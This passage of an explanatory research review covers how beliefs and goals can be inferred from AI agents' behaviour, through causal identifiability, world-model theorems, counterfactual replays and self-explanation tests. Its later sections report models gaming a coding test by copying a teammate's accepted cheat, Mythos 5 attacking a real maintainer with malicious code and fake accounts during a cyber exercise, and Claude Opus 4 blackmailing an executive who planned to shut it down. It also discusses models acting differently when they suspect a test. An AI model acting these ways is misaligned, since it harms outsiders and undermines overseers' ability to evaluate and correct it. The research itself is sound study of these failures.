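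An observer can also narrow the range by studying a system that is grounded in several environments, or by knowing part of the causal structure, such as which variables have no hidden common causes. Weaker assumptions widen the range. Each entry in the next table is the worst case for one treatment's advantage over the other, as the system estimates it. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the other's entry were above zero.

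| What the observer can assume | A over B | B over A |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Beliefs within 0.1 of the true probabilities (total variation distance) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The system pursues a proxy that is good at least 90% of the time when the real outcome is | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| An unknown change that puts 90% of patients at the first level | −0.55 | −1 |
| A completely unspecified change in blood pressure | −1 | −1 |

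The last row means that no amount of past behaviour would help. If the system knows that something has changed but the observer knows nothing about what the system expects, the observer can't rule out any action.

Beliefs about individual cases can be even harder to infer. The system in the example could believe that no patients would do well on treatment B but badly on treatment A, or that 40% of all patients would. Both beliefs fit the same success rates. Bellot and colleagues prove that, for one counterfactual definition of fairness, a system's behaviour can never show that it believes its decision is unfair.

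The assumptions are a best case for language model agents. An agent's environment doesn't come with a short list of variables, and nobody observes the agent's utility, so these results don't provide a practical way to forecast what it will do. They do show that even a long record of good behaviour may not be enough to predict an ideal agent's next choice.

### Competent agents must encode a world model

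If we know how much an agent values a prize, the most it will pay for a chance to win it shows how likely it thinks it is to win. An agent that values the prize at 40 and will pay up to 8 must put the probability at 0.2. Researchers at Google DeepMind have used the same idea to prove that sufficiently capable agents must have learned how their environment works.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals. For every such goal, it succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. They prove that its choices then determine the probability $P$ of each transition in the environment, meaning the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

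$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For example, if an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, we could use its choices to estimate a transition probability of 0.5 to within 0.1.

The proof has the agent bet on its environment. Suppose a script succeeds 70% of the time. The agent can press key 1 and aim for at most $k$ successes in ten runs, or press key 2 and aim for more than $k$. The chance of at most six successes is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. An ideal agent therefore presses key 2 when $k$ is six or less and key 1 when $k$ is seven or more. An observer who sees only which key the agent presses for each $k$ can estimate the script's success rate as 7/10.

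Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. Such an agent's choice may show that one action is more likely to work than another, but not how likely either is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect short-sighted agents needn't have learned any transition probabilities.

The method was also tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

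An earlier theorem covers changes to the environment rather than new goals. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent chooses optimally under a large enough set of changes, its choices determine the causal graph of everything that affects its utility, in almost all decision tasks of the kind it studies. If the choices are only nearly optimal, they determine an approximate causal model. The proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment, which rules out most real agents. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes that assumption.

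Adapting to a changed environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. An agent might know that error messages and slow responses appear together without knowing which causes the other. That knowledge may be enough for any goal in the usual environment, but not for predicting whether responses will speed up if an engineer suppresses the error messages.

### What the theorems imply for language models

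The theorem on goals originally covered only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation, but language models usually sample their outputs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose at random, if $\delta$ is below one half. Otherwise, an agent could choose its key by tossing a coin, and its choice would reveal nothing. The paper also covers agents that can't see the full state of their environment.

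So if a language model agent is good enough at long tasks in some environment, its policy must encode how that environment behaves. This counts against the idea that such an agent could succeed by relying on surface patterns alone. But the theorems don't establish that any particular agent is good enough, and they assume a finite environment in which every state can always be reached from every other. Real environments can violate the reachability assumption, for example when an agent deletes a file that has no backup.

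These theorems also don't show that an agent uses its world model. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it, and that it supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows. Some of Cifuentes's results illustrate this for partly hidden environments, where an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. The best strategy for the goals in the proof is to choose the first action carefully and then act at random. The result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

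The theorems also take the agent's goal as given, so they can't be used to discover a hidden one. They recover only general facts, such as how often a script succeeds, whereas an explanation like "It believed that these files were scratch work" describes what the agent took to be true on one occasion. An agent can have an excellent model of file systems and still be wrong about one folder.

### How hard do language models try?

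If an agent does badly, it may lack the ability or it may not be pursuing the goal very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

$$\frac{\text{actual score} - \text{score of random choices}}{\text{score with full use of abilities} - \text{score of random choices}}$$

Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high on average, and a model is capable of building one 18 cm high but builds one 17 cm high. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3. A weak model can still get the full score of 1 if it fully uses its abilities.

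They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a text-based world with three to five blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. The models could measure a block as often as they liked. The four main tasks were to:

- build the highest possible tower from two blocks after measuring them;
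- divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible;
- plan and build such towers despite distractions and a 20% chance that each action would be replaced by a random one;
- do all of this without being told the heights.

To estimate each model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested it separately on subtasks, such as estimating the height of one block. They ran each task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks. They then used 10,000 simulations to work out how well the model would do on the main task if it performed every part as well as it did the subtasks.

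Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they appeared to fall somewhat short on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got 10.17 and 10.29 cm for two of them. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. Measurements of blocks that size are typically off by about 1 cm, so the readings couldn't show which block was taller.

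The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the measuring task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with the encouragement, it still performed well below what its abilities allowed.

The score has the same problem as the refused bet, though. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing the assigned goal weakly, or it might also have a goal of being brief. Everitt and colleagues measure only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt, and acknowledge that other goals could compete with it. The models were also all available by April 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the agents people use now.

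### Is this only a convenient description?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that language models have beliefs or goals. A bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, but we need not suppose that it has any such thought. Bellot and colleagues, who use this example, don't claim that an AI system's actual workings resemble the causal model they attribute to it. Richens and colleagues point out that classical theorems of decision theory let us fit beliefs and a utility to an agent's behaviour without showing that it has learned anything. We could do this even for a program that picks actions at random.

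The best reply is that a convenient description can still be false. Describing the rock in the pipe as wanting to stop the water fits everything the rock has done so far, but it also wrongly implies that the rock would do something different in a wider pipe. Similarly, if agent A trusts what it is told and values the prize at 40, it should pay up to 36 for the bet when told that the probability of winning is 0.9, and up to 20 when told that it is 0.5. If it pays up to 36 in the first case but only 5 in the second, no single value of the prize fits both amounts.

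We could always make the description fit by adding another variable, such as a dislike of risk, but each added variable makes the description less informative unless it also leads to new predictions.

Beliefs and goals can be treated as variables in a causal abstraction, which can be accurate without resembling anything in a human mind. They then have to meet the same standard as other variables, so every way of giving an agent the same belief should have the same effect on what it does. To test whether an agent deleted a folder because it believed the files were scratch work, an investigator could indicate that the files are needed by renaming the folder, adding a note inside it, or having the user say so. If each of these prevents the deletion about equally often, "believes the files are needed" is a reasonable variable. If only renaming the folder prevents it, the agent was responding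 to the folder's name, and the causal model should use the name as the variable instead.

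## What do reruns of agents with one circumstance changed show?

To find out whether an agent deleted a folder because of the folder's name, an investigator can rename the folder and run the agent again. Running a similar test on a single reply only requires editing the prompt. But an agent may take hundreds of steps in an environment with its own randomness, so the new run can differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the name.

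### Rerunning a long task

Suppose a rerun has a 5% chance at each step of departing from the original run by luck alone. After 50 steps, only $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, of reruns would still match the original. A different ending in a single changed run is therefore very weak evidence that the change caused it, and the investigator has to compare many reruns with and without the change.

An early change also affects what the agent encounters later. If the new name prompts the agent to list the folder's contents, it will see file names it didn't see in the original run, and seeing them may prevent the deletion. The rerun measures the total effect of the name, including the effect of the listing. To separate the name's direct effect from the listing's, the investigator would have to show the agent the same listing under both names.

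The environment is usually harder to restore than the agent. A program can replay a website's recorded responses only while the agent keeps sending the same requests. A sandbox can restore deleted files, but nobody can reverse the effect of an email that a customer has already read. Investigators therefore use environments they can reset, or replace the environment with a simulator, in which case the answer depends on how good the simulator is.

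### A counterfactual for a phone network

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, by Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, extends token replay to an agent that acts on an environment. A network operator writes a prompt $X$, the agent turns it into a configuration $A$, the network returns measurements $Z$, and the agent writes a report $Y$. Each of the last three has its own noise:

$$A = f_A(X, U_A), \qquad Z = f_Z(A, U_Z), \qquad Y = f_Y(X, A, Z, U_Y)$$

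The operator then asks what the report would have said if the prompt had been different. The agent's token noise, $U_A$ and $U_Y$, is on record because the agent uses a Gumbel-max sampler. Nobody records the network's noise $U_Z$, which includes things like fluctuations in the radio signal, so Farzaneh and colleagues infer it with a simulator. They run the simulator many times with known noise and train a neural network to recover the noise from the configuration and the measurements. The trained neural network then takes the real configuration and measurements and produces a plausible value of $U_Z$. The agent runs on the new prompt with its old token noise, the simulator runs the new configuration with the inferred network noise, and the agent writes a new report.

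The test case was a 5G base station, with Llama 3 8B as the agent. The prompts specified the number of devices, the traffic for each device, the length of the run and the rule for sharing capacity. The "real" network was itself an emulator, and the simulator was a simplified version of it that left out rapid signal fading. The comparison covered 100 edited prompts:

| Method | Throughput error | Delay error | Report judged closest to the truth |
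|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with inferred noise | 0.15 | 0.35 | 92% |
| Fresh rerun on the "real" network | 0.28 | 0.52 | 8% |
| Fresh rerun on the simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0% |

The errors are average absolute differences from the true counterfactual, and GPT-4 judged the reports. Replay did better than a fresh rerun even though the rerun had access to the "real" network.

However, Farzaneh and colleagues obtained the "true" counterfactual by rerunning the emulator with the same random seed. This favors any method that uses the original episode. A fresh rerun draws new noise, so it would differ from this counterfactual even if it sampled from the right distribution.

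A fairer comparison would set replay against the average of many fresh reruns. If the noise is roughly bell-shaped, a single rerun has an average error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as the error of that average, because the single rerun adds its own noise to the target's. Averaging might therefore have reduced the throughput error from 0.28 to about 0.20. Replay would still have had the lower error, but by a smaller margin than in the table.

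The errors fell as Farzaneh and colleagues added more realistic signal behavior to the simulator in stages, and the earliest additions reduced them most. Some error remained even when the simulator had the same dynamics as the emulator, because the noise still had to be inferred. Each test episode consists of one configuration and one report, and the researchers leave agents that act over many turns to future work.

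### A set of answers with a guarantee

The inferred noise is a guess, and different guesses can produce different reports. Farzaneh and colleagues therefore also return a set of reports. They decide how large the set must be with a *conformal* method, which uses past cases with known answers.

The method generates reports one at a time. It keeps a report if its quality score is high enough and it isn't too similar to those already kept, and it stops once the best report is good enough. The thresholds for these three rules were chosen by trying many settings on 150 calibration episodes for which the true counterfactual report was known. A setting misses an episode if none of the reports it keeps is an acceptable match for the true one.

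Suppose the operator will tolerate a miss rate of 10%. A setting with a true miss rate of exactly 10% would miss 15 of the 150 episodes on average, and 8 or fewer only about 3% of the time. Someone testing that setting alone could accept it at the usual 5% level if it missed 8 episodes, but not if it missed 9. Testing many settings requires a stricter cutoff, since one of them might do well by luck. If no setting passes, the method returns no set.

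In symbols, let $R$ be the chosen setting's miss rate on new episodes. The guarantee is

$$P(R \le \epsilon) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the miss rate the operator will tolerate, and $\delta$ is the chance that an unlucky calibration set leads to a bad choice. In the experiments, the measured miss rate stayed close to the tolerated one.

The guarantee holds even if the simulator is poor, although a poor simulator needs more attempts to produce an acceptable report. But it holds only on average, over episodes like those used for calibration, so the operator can't tell from it whether a particular set contains the truth. It also depends on a language model's judgment of which reports match. The most serious practical problem is that calibration needs true counterfactuals, and an operator of a physical network can't rerun past radio conditions with the same seed.

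### Which step caused the failure?

When an agent fails, developers usually want to know which step went wrong. A person or a language model can read the log and guess. Several recent methods test such guesses by changing a step and rerunning the agent from that point.

*AgenTracer* (2025) replaces an agent's actions with guidance from an "oracle" to find the step that decided the failure. It also plants errors to create failures with known causes. The two techniques produced more than 2,000 labelled failures across six datasets. *AgenTracer* uses these labels to train a small model that locates errors from the log, without replaying the run.

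*DoVer* (2025) describes a system that forms a hypothesis about why a group of agents failed, makes a targeted change and checks whether the change helps. The tests used web searches and math problems. The system must save and restore the agents' state partway through a run, and adding this to existing software took considerable engineering.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) proposes redrawing a step from the agent's own probabilities instead of correcting it. The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose an agent that misreads a date early on has a 10% chance of finishing its task, compared with 90% if it reads the date correctly. Correcting the date raises the chance of success by 80 percentage points. But if the agent reads such dates correctly only a quarter of the time, redrawing the step raises the chance by 20 points, to 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%. The 80-point gain is useful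 to someone building a date checker, and the 20-point gain shows how much depended on bad luck at that step.

Neither method necessarily finds the original mistake. If the agent made the error at step two but had a chance to recheck the date at step nine, forcing it to recheck could also make the run succeed. *ReplayRCA* (2026) states this limitation explicitly, since its benchmark gives credit for a change that works, which may not be at the earliest cause.

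Changing one step at a time can also miss causes. If an agent misreads the date and uses the wrong file, and either error is enough to ruin the task, the task still fails when only one is corrected. *Causal Agent Replay* handles such interactions with Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over different combinations of other changes. This requires many more replays. The published validation used artificial cases with known answers.

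### Copying a teammate's cheat

Reruns can also test explanations of why agents misbehave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code that targeted that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the problem. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using GPT-5.6-luna.

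Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of agents that had seen only honest work. But these figures seem to come from teams whose members wrote the shared record themselves. Some problems may be easier to cheat on than others, which would make both an agent and its teammates more likely to cheat on them, even if the agent ignored the record.

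Vaid avoided this difficulty by planting the records. The agents in each group got the same problems, and only the number of accepted cheats in the record differed:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Planting one accepted cheat in the records raised GPT-5.6-luna's cheating rate by 52 points, compared with a 90-point gap when the records weren't planted. Most of the difference between these figures comes from the groups that saw no cheat, whose cheating rate was 44% with planted records and 4% with unplanted ones. We would expect this if teams with honest records were mostly working on problems that rarely tempt anyone to cheat.

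These rates also narrow down a counterfactual. For GPT-5.6-luna, the rates of 44% and 96% imply that between 40% and 44% of agents would cheat either way. So if an agent cheated after seeing one accepted cheat, the chance that it would have cheated without it is between 40/96 and 44/96, or 42–46%. For GPT-4.1, the chance is at most 9/86, or about 10%. (Both ranges ignore sampling error.)

Agents might copy a cheat because its label suggests that cheating is allowed, or because the code shows them how to do it. Vaid tested this by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and that the cheater had been penalized, the cheating rate fell from 96% to 68%. So the label matters, although fear of a penalty could account for some of the drop. Since 68% still cheated, permission probably isn't the whole explanation.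 In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who then saw one cheated anyway.

In their written reasoning, the agents often cited the acceptance as a reason to copy. Vaid treats the label experiments as stronger evidence, because written reasoning can leave out what caused the behavior.

Two more experiments tested how the influence carried over to a second problem. When the record for the first problem showed an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the second problem's record was empty. When the first record was also empty, 32% did. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the carry-over therefore depended on something in the conversation that the notes left out.

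Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat.

### Telling an agent that its target is real

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Instead, the model tried to attack a real software maintainer unconnected to the exercise, submitting malicious code and using fake accounts to press for its approval. AISI (2026) reported that the attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Anthropic considered the behavior severe.

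Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", which suggests it may have attacked them because it believed they were simulated. If so, convincing it that they were real should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the worst run from just before the model submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, software periodically replaces an agent's history with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet connection was live. They then let the agent continue for up to 50 turns, using a simulator to invent the responses so that the agent couldn't reach the real internet. In separate copies of the run, they asked the model directly about the maintainer.

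With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But the edits didn't lower the attack rate. With all 16 edits, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of 89% or more. When the summary also contained a section telling the agent not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

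So the explanation that the agent believed its targets were simulated doesn't fit well. The prohibition had a large effect, while the facts about the maintainer had no detectable effect, even though one of the 16 edits stated that the maintainer was outside the authorized targets. In a simplified model of this agent with only one variable, "has been told not to attack" would be a better predictor than "believes the target is real".

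The belief might still play some part, because the edits gave the model evidence for it but did not fix what the model believed. Järviniemi and colleagues questioned the model after every turn of the 25 runs with all the edits. As the attack went on, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated. Another model judged that the responses the agent had received were evidence against this in 18 of the runs and supported a link to the exercise in only one. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's conclusions seem to depend partly on what would let it finish its task.

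The starting point also limits what the replays show. The edited summary still described the attack plan and listed its next steps, so the experiment tested whether the agent would abandon a plan already under way. An agent that had the same facts from the beginning might never have made the plan. Because the replays all start from one especially bad run, their 100% attack rate is weak evidence of how often the full exercise leads to an attack.

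Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack even when given summaries that led them to say, when asked, that continuing would harm real people. The size of the gap depends on the wording of the question. Only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

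### Sorting runs by what the model wrote

Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment examined a similar belief by comparing runs that all used the same prompt. Claude Opus 4 managed a fictional company's email and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The prompt, one of several versions, asked the model to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Anthropic sorted the runs by which of the two the model wrote that it was in. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it described as real and 6.5% of those it described as tests.

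It's tempting to conclude that the model behaves much worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. That may be true, but sorting can produce the same figures when the belief has no effect. Imagine that half of all runs start with a careful reading of the emails and half with a hasty one:

| Type of run | Writes that it is a test | Commits blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 4% |
| Hasty | 5% | 58% |

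Within each type of run, hasty or careful, the model is equally likely to commit blackmail whether it writes that the situation is real or that it is being tested. But about 55% of the runs in which it writes that the situation is real end in blackmail, because nearly all of them are hasty. The rate is only about 7% when it writes that it is being tested, because most of those runs are careful. Persuading the model that every situation was a test would not change how often it commits blackmail.

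The influence could also run from the act to the statement. A model already inclined to go ahead might write whatever makes that seem reasonable. The questioning of Mythos 5 partly supports this, since the model's answers shifted as the attack continued, without new evidence to justify the shift.

Assigning the circumstances avoids both problems. An experimenter could randomly add signs of a test to half of the prompts, then compare all the runs in each half, whatever the model wrote. Suppose these signs raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested from 20% to 60%, and lowered blackmail from 45% to 41%. If the signs affected blackmail only by changing the model's belief that it was being tested, and its statements reported that belief accurately, the belief would lower blackmail by 4/40, or 10 percentage points, in the runs where the signs changed it, compared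 with the almost 49 points estimated by sorting runs by what the model wrote.

Those are strong assumptions, because a sign that it's a test might also remind the model of rules about good conduct. Using several different signs would help to check this. It would also help to separate two beliefs that people often merge: that someone is checking the model's conduct, which gives it a reason to behave well, and that nobody real will get hurt, which removes one. A single variable for whether the model thinks the situation is real would combine them.

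In a larger set of 100 simulated exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. But Anthropic's newer models also suspected far more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of its runs. The improvement could come from better training or from this suspicion, and separating the two would require exercises that the newer models don't recognize as tests.

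## Do causal explanations predict what a model does after its prompt is edited?

The replays of Mythos 5's attack tested an explanation by checking what it predicted. Many explanations of a model's behavior can be tested this way. Nobody can look up the true cause, but an explanation usually implies something about how the model would respond to other prompts, and anyone with access to the model can run those prompts.

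*Counterfactual simulatability* is how much an explanation helps an observer predict what a model does on edited inputs.

### Eagles and penguins

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) were the first to measure whether a model's explanations in ordinary language predict what it does after its prompt is edited. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

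A model's explanation can fail to predict its answer to an edited prompt even when the explanation is true of the world. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. When asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no.

To score an explanation, Chen and colleagues have language models write related questions. A person reads the explanation and works out what the model should answer to each one, skipping any that the explanation doesn't settle. If $C^*$ is the set of remaining questions, $h(x')$ the answer the person expects to question $x'$, and $o(x')$ the model's actual answer, then

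$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{number of questions in } C^* \text{ with } h(x') = o(x')}{\text{number of questions in } C^*}$$

A second score, *generality*, is one minus the average similarity between the questions in $C^*$. "Muslims don't eat pork" answers a narrower set of questions than "humans don't eat meat", so it is less general.

On yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81–84% and GPT-3.5's about 77%. Precision was similar whether the model wrote its explanation before or after its answer. It had almost no correlation (about 0.01) with how convincing people found the explanation, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make those explanations more accurate.

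A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would have guessed with no explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore tests how well people and language-model judges predict a model's behavior before and after they see an explanation. Any improvement is the explanation's contribution.

### When the explanation is an edited prompt

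A model can also explain its output by giving a counterfactual, for example "I would have rated this patient low-risk if their blood pressure had been 110". This explanation is easy to check because it is a prediction of the model's output on one edited prompt.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models this way. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B correctly solved a problem about a box of sweets whose final weight was 16 pounds. The researchers asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. It changed the starting weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When it got the revised problem in a new conversation, it answered 26. (A starting weight of 3.5 pounds would have worked.)

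The models' revisions produced the intended answer at most 13% of the time on math problems like this one. The rate was higher for movie review sentiment, ranging from 42% to 99% depending on the model.

The check has to be done in a new conversation. Mistral Small's success rate on math rose from 0% to 86% when the original exchange was still in its context, perhaps because the model could copy the target answer from the request. A user who asks a follow-up question in the same chat could easily conclude that the model understands itself.

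An edit that changes a model's answer may still reveal little about how the model decides. Suppose a model rates patients as high-risk when their blood pressure is above 120, and a patient has 135. If the model states that a reading of 70 would have changed its rating, this is true but not very informative, because 70 is far below the cutoff. Stating that 132 would have changed it is false, since 132 is still above 120.

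In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured both problems in seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3. They used small prediction tasks, such as guessing from someone's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. They asked each model about every combination of inputs, so they knew the smallest change that would alter each answer.

Without further instructions, the models usually proposed changes that worked but were far too large. In 46% of the cases where o3 had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it chose the largest house the task allowed. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models' changes were often too small. On the income task, the share of changes that altered the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Even with that instruction, the models found the smallest working change only 15% of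 the time across all tasks.

Larger models seem to do better, at least at editing a text to change their own answers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters. Each doubling in size went with a 12-point rise in the share of edits that worked. The edits also stayed close to the original text, but they may not have been the smallest that would work. That is much harder to establish for ordinary prose than for a table of numbers.

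They also asked the models to name the key evidence before editing it. The edits then more closely matched the evidence that people had marked, but changed the models' answers less often. As with plausibility in Chen and colleagues' study, the explanations looked better without becoming more accurate.

Most of these tests made the models answer as predictably as possible. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) study sampled outputs in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*. They ask how editing the prompt changes the probability that the output has some property, such as being toxic, and use a classifier to detect the property.

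### Finding causes by experiment

Much of the research on self-explanation plants a known cause in the prompt, such as a hint that the answer is B, and tests whether the model's explanation cites it. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for causes of behavior that arises on its own. Its system, CHIVE, works in four steps.

1. *Sample.* The target model writes 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
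2. *Screen.* Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question that defines the behavior for the rest of the investigation.
3. *Investigate.* An Opus agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behavior now occurs.
4. *Verify.* A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

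One investigation concerned a mistake by Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A user's animation script contained a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, which returned

`Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`

With the inputs 10 and 2, the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually described the range as running from 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. Other edits gave a fuller picture:

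| Edit | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| `max` and `min` become `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Only `max` becomes `a` | 17% |
| Only `min` becomes `offset` | 7% |
| The names become `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| The rest of the script is removed | 93% |
| A comment explains what each parameter does | 73% |
| The user asks for bugs in the function | 43% |

The agent concluded that names suggesting the two ends of a range mislead Gemma, especially in combination. This seems right, but the agent also reported that it had refuted the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out bugs in order to seem helpful. That claim is weak, because asking for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, so they use only the measured rates to score predictions.

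They turn the experiments into claims that an edit changes how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discard claims with changes in between, because two samples of 30 responses can easily differ by 13 points by chance. This makes the labels more reliable but removes moderate effects that a real investigator would have to deal with, such as the 44-point effect of asking for bugs.

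These experiments only compare reruns, but the rates for `randomNum` nearly determine the counterfactual. If a particular response contained the error, the chance that it would still have contained the error with the parameters renamed is at most 1/26, or about 4%, ignoring sampling error.

### Tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test whether tools for looking inside a model help to explain what it does. All three tools read activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text:

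- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* describes an activation in a passage of text.
- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation down into features, each with a short label such as "city names".

A predictor model read a transcript and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also call one of the tools up to five times. The main score was AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma:

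| Predictor sees | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also didn't help when the target model was Qwen3-8B.

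The researchers tried hard to overturn this result, but nothing they tried produced an improvement. They varied the number of tool calls and the amount of text each call covered, rewrote the prompts by hand, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing how the predictor used each tool. They also restored the claims they had filtered out for vague causes, confounded edits or results that didn't reproduce.

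The tools did affect the predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8 predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. These figures imply that overall accuracy fell by about two points, from roughly 73.5% to 71.5%.

### Why the tools didn't help

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior in question, but almost never stated that one caused the other. In a subset of 479 true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated this link for only three (0.6%). Reading its output for every token in the transcript, rather than only the tokens the predictor chose, raised this to 1.2%.

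The outputs contained weaker clues, but these mostly repeated information already in the transcript. The clues alone predicted the right answer with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript alone. Combining the two raised the AUROC by only 0.001 over the transcript alone.

Sometimes the clues were misleading. In one case, a user asked what goals Twitch streamers set, without naming a channel. Gemma called a tool to look up the channel "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool, and Gemma stopped using it when the default changed. The autoencoder's output contained phrases about famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor therefore lowered its estimated probability that changing the default would matter, from 0.56 to 0.32.

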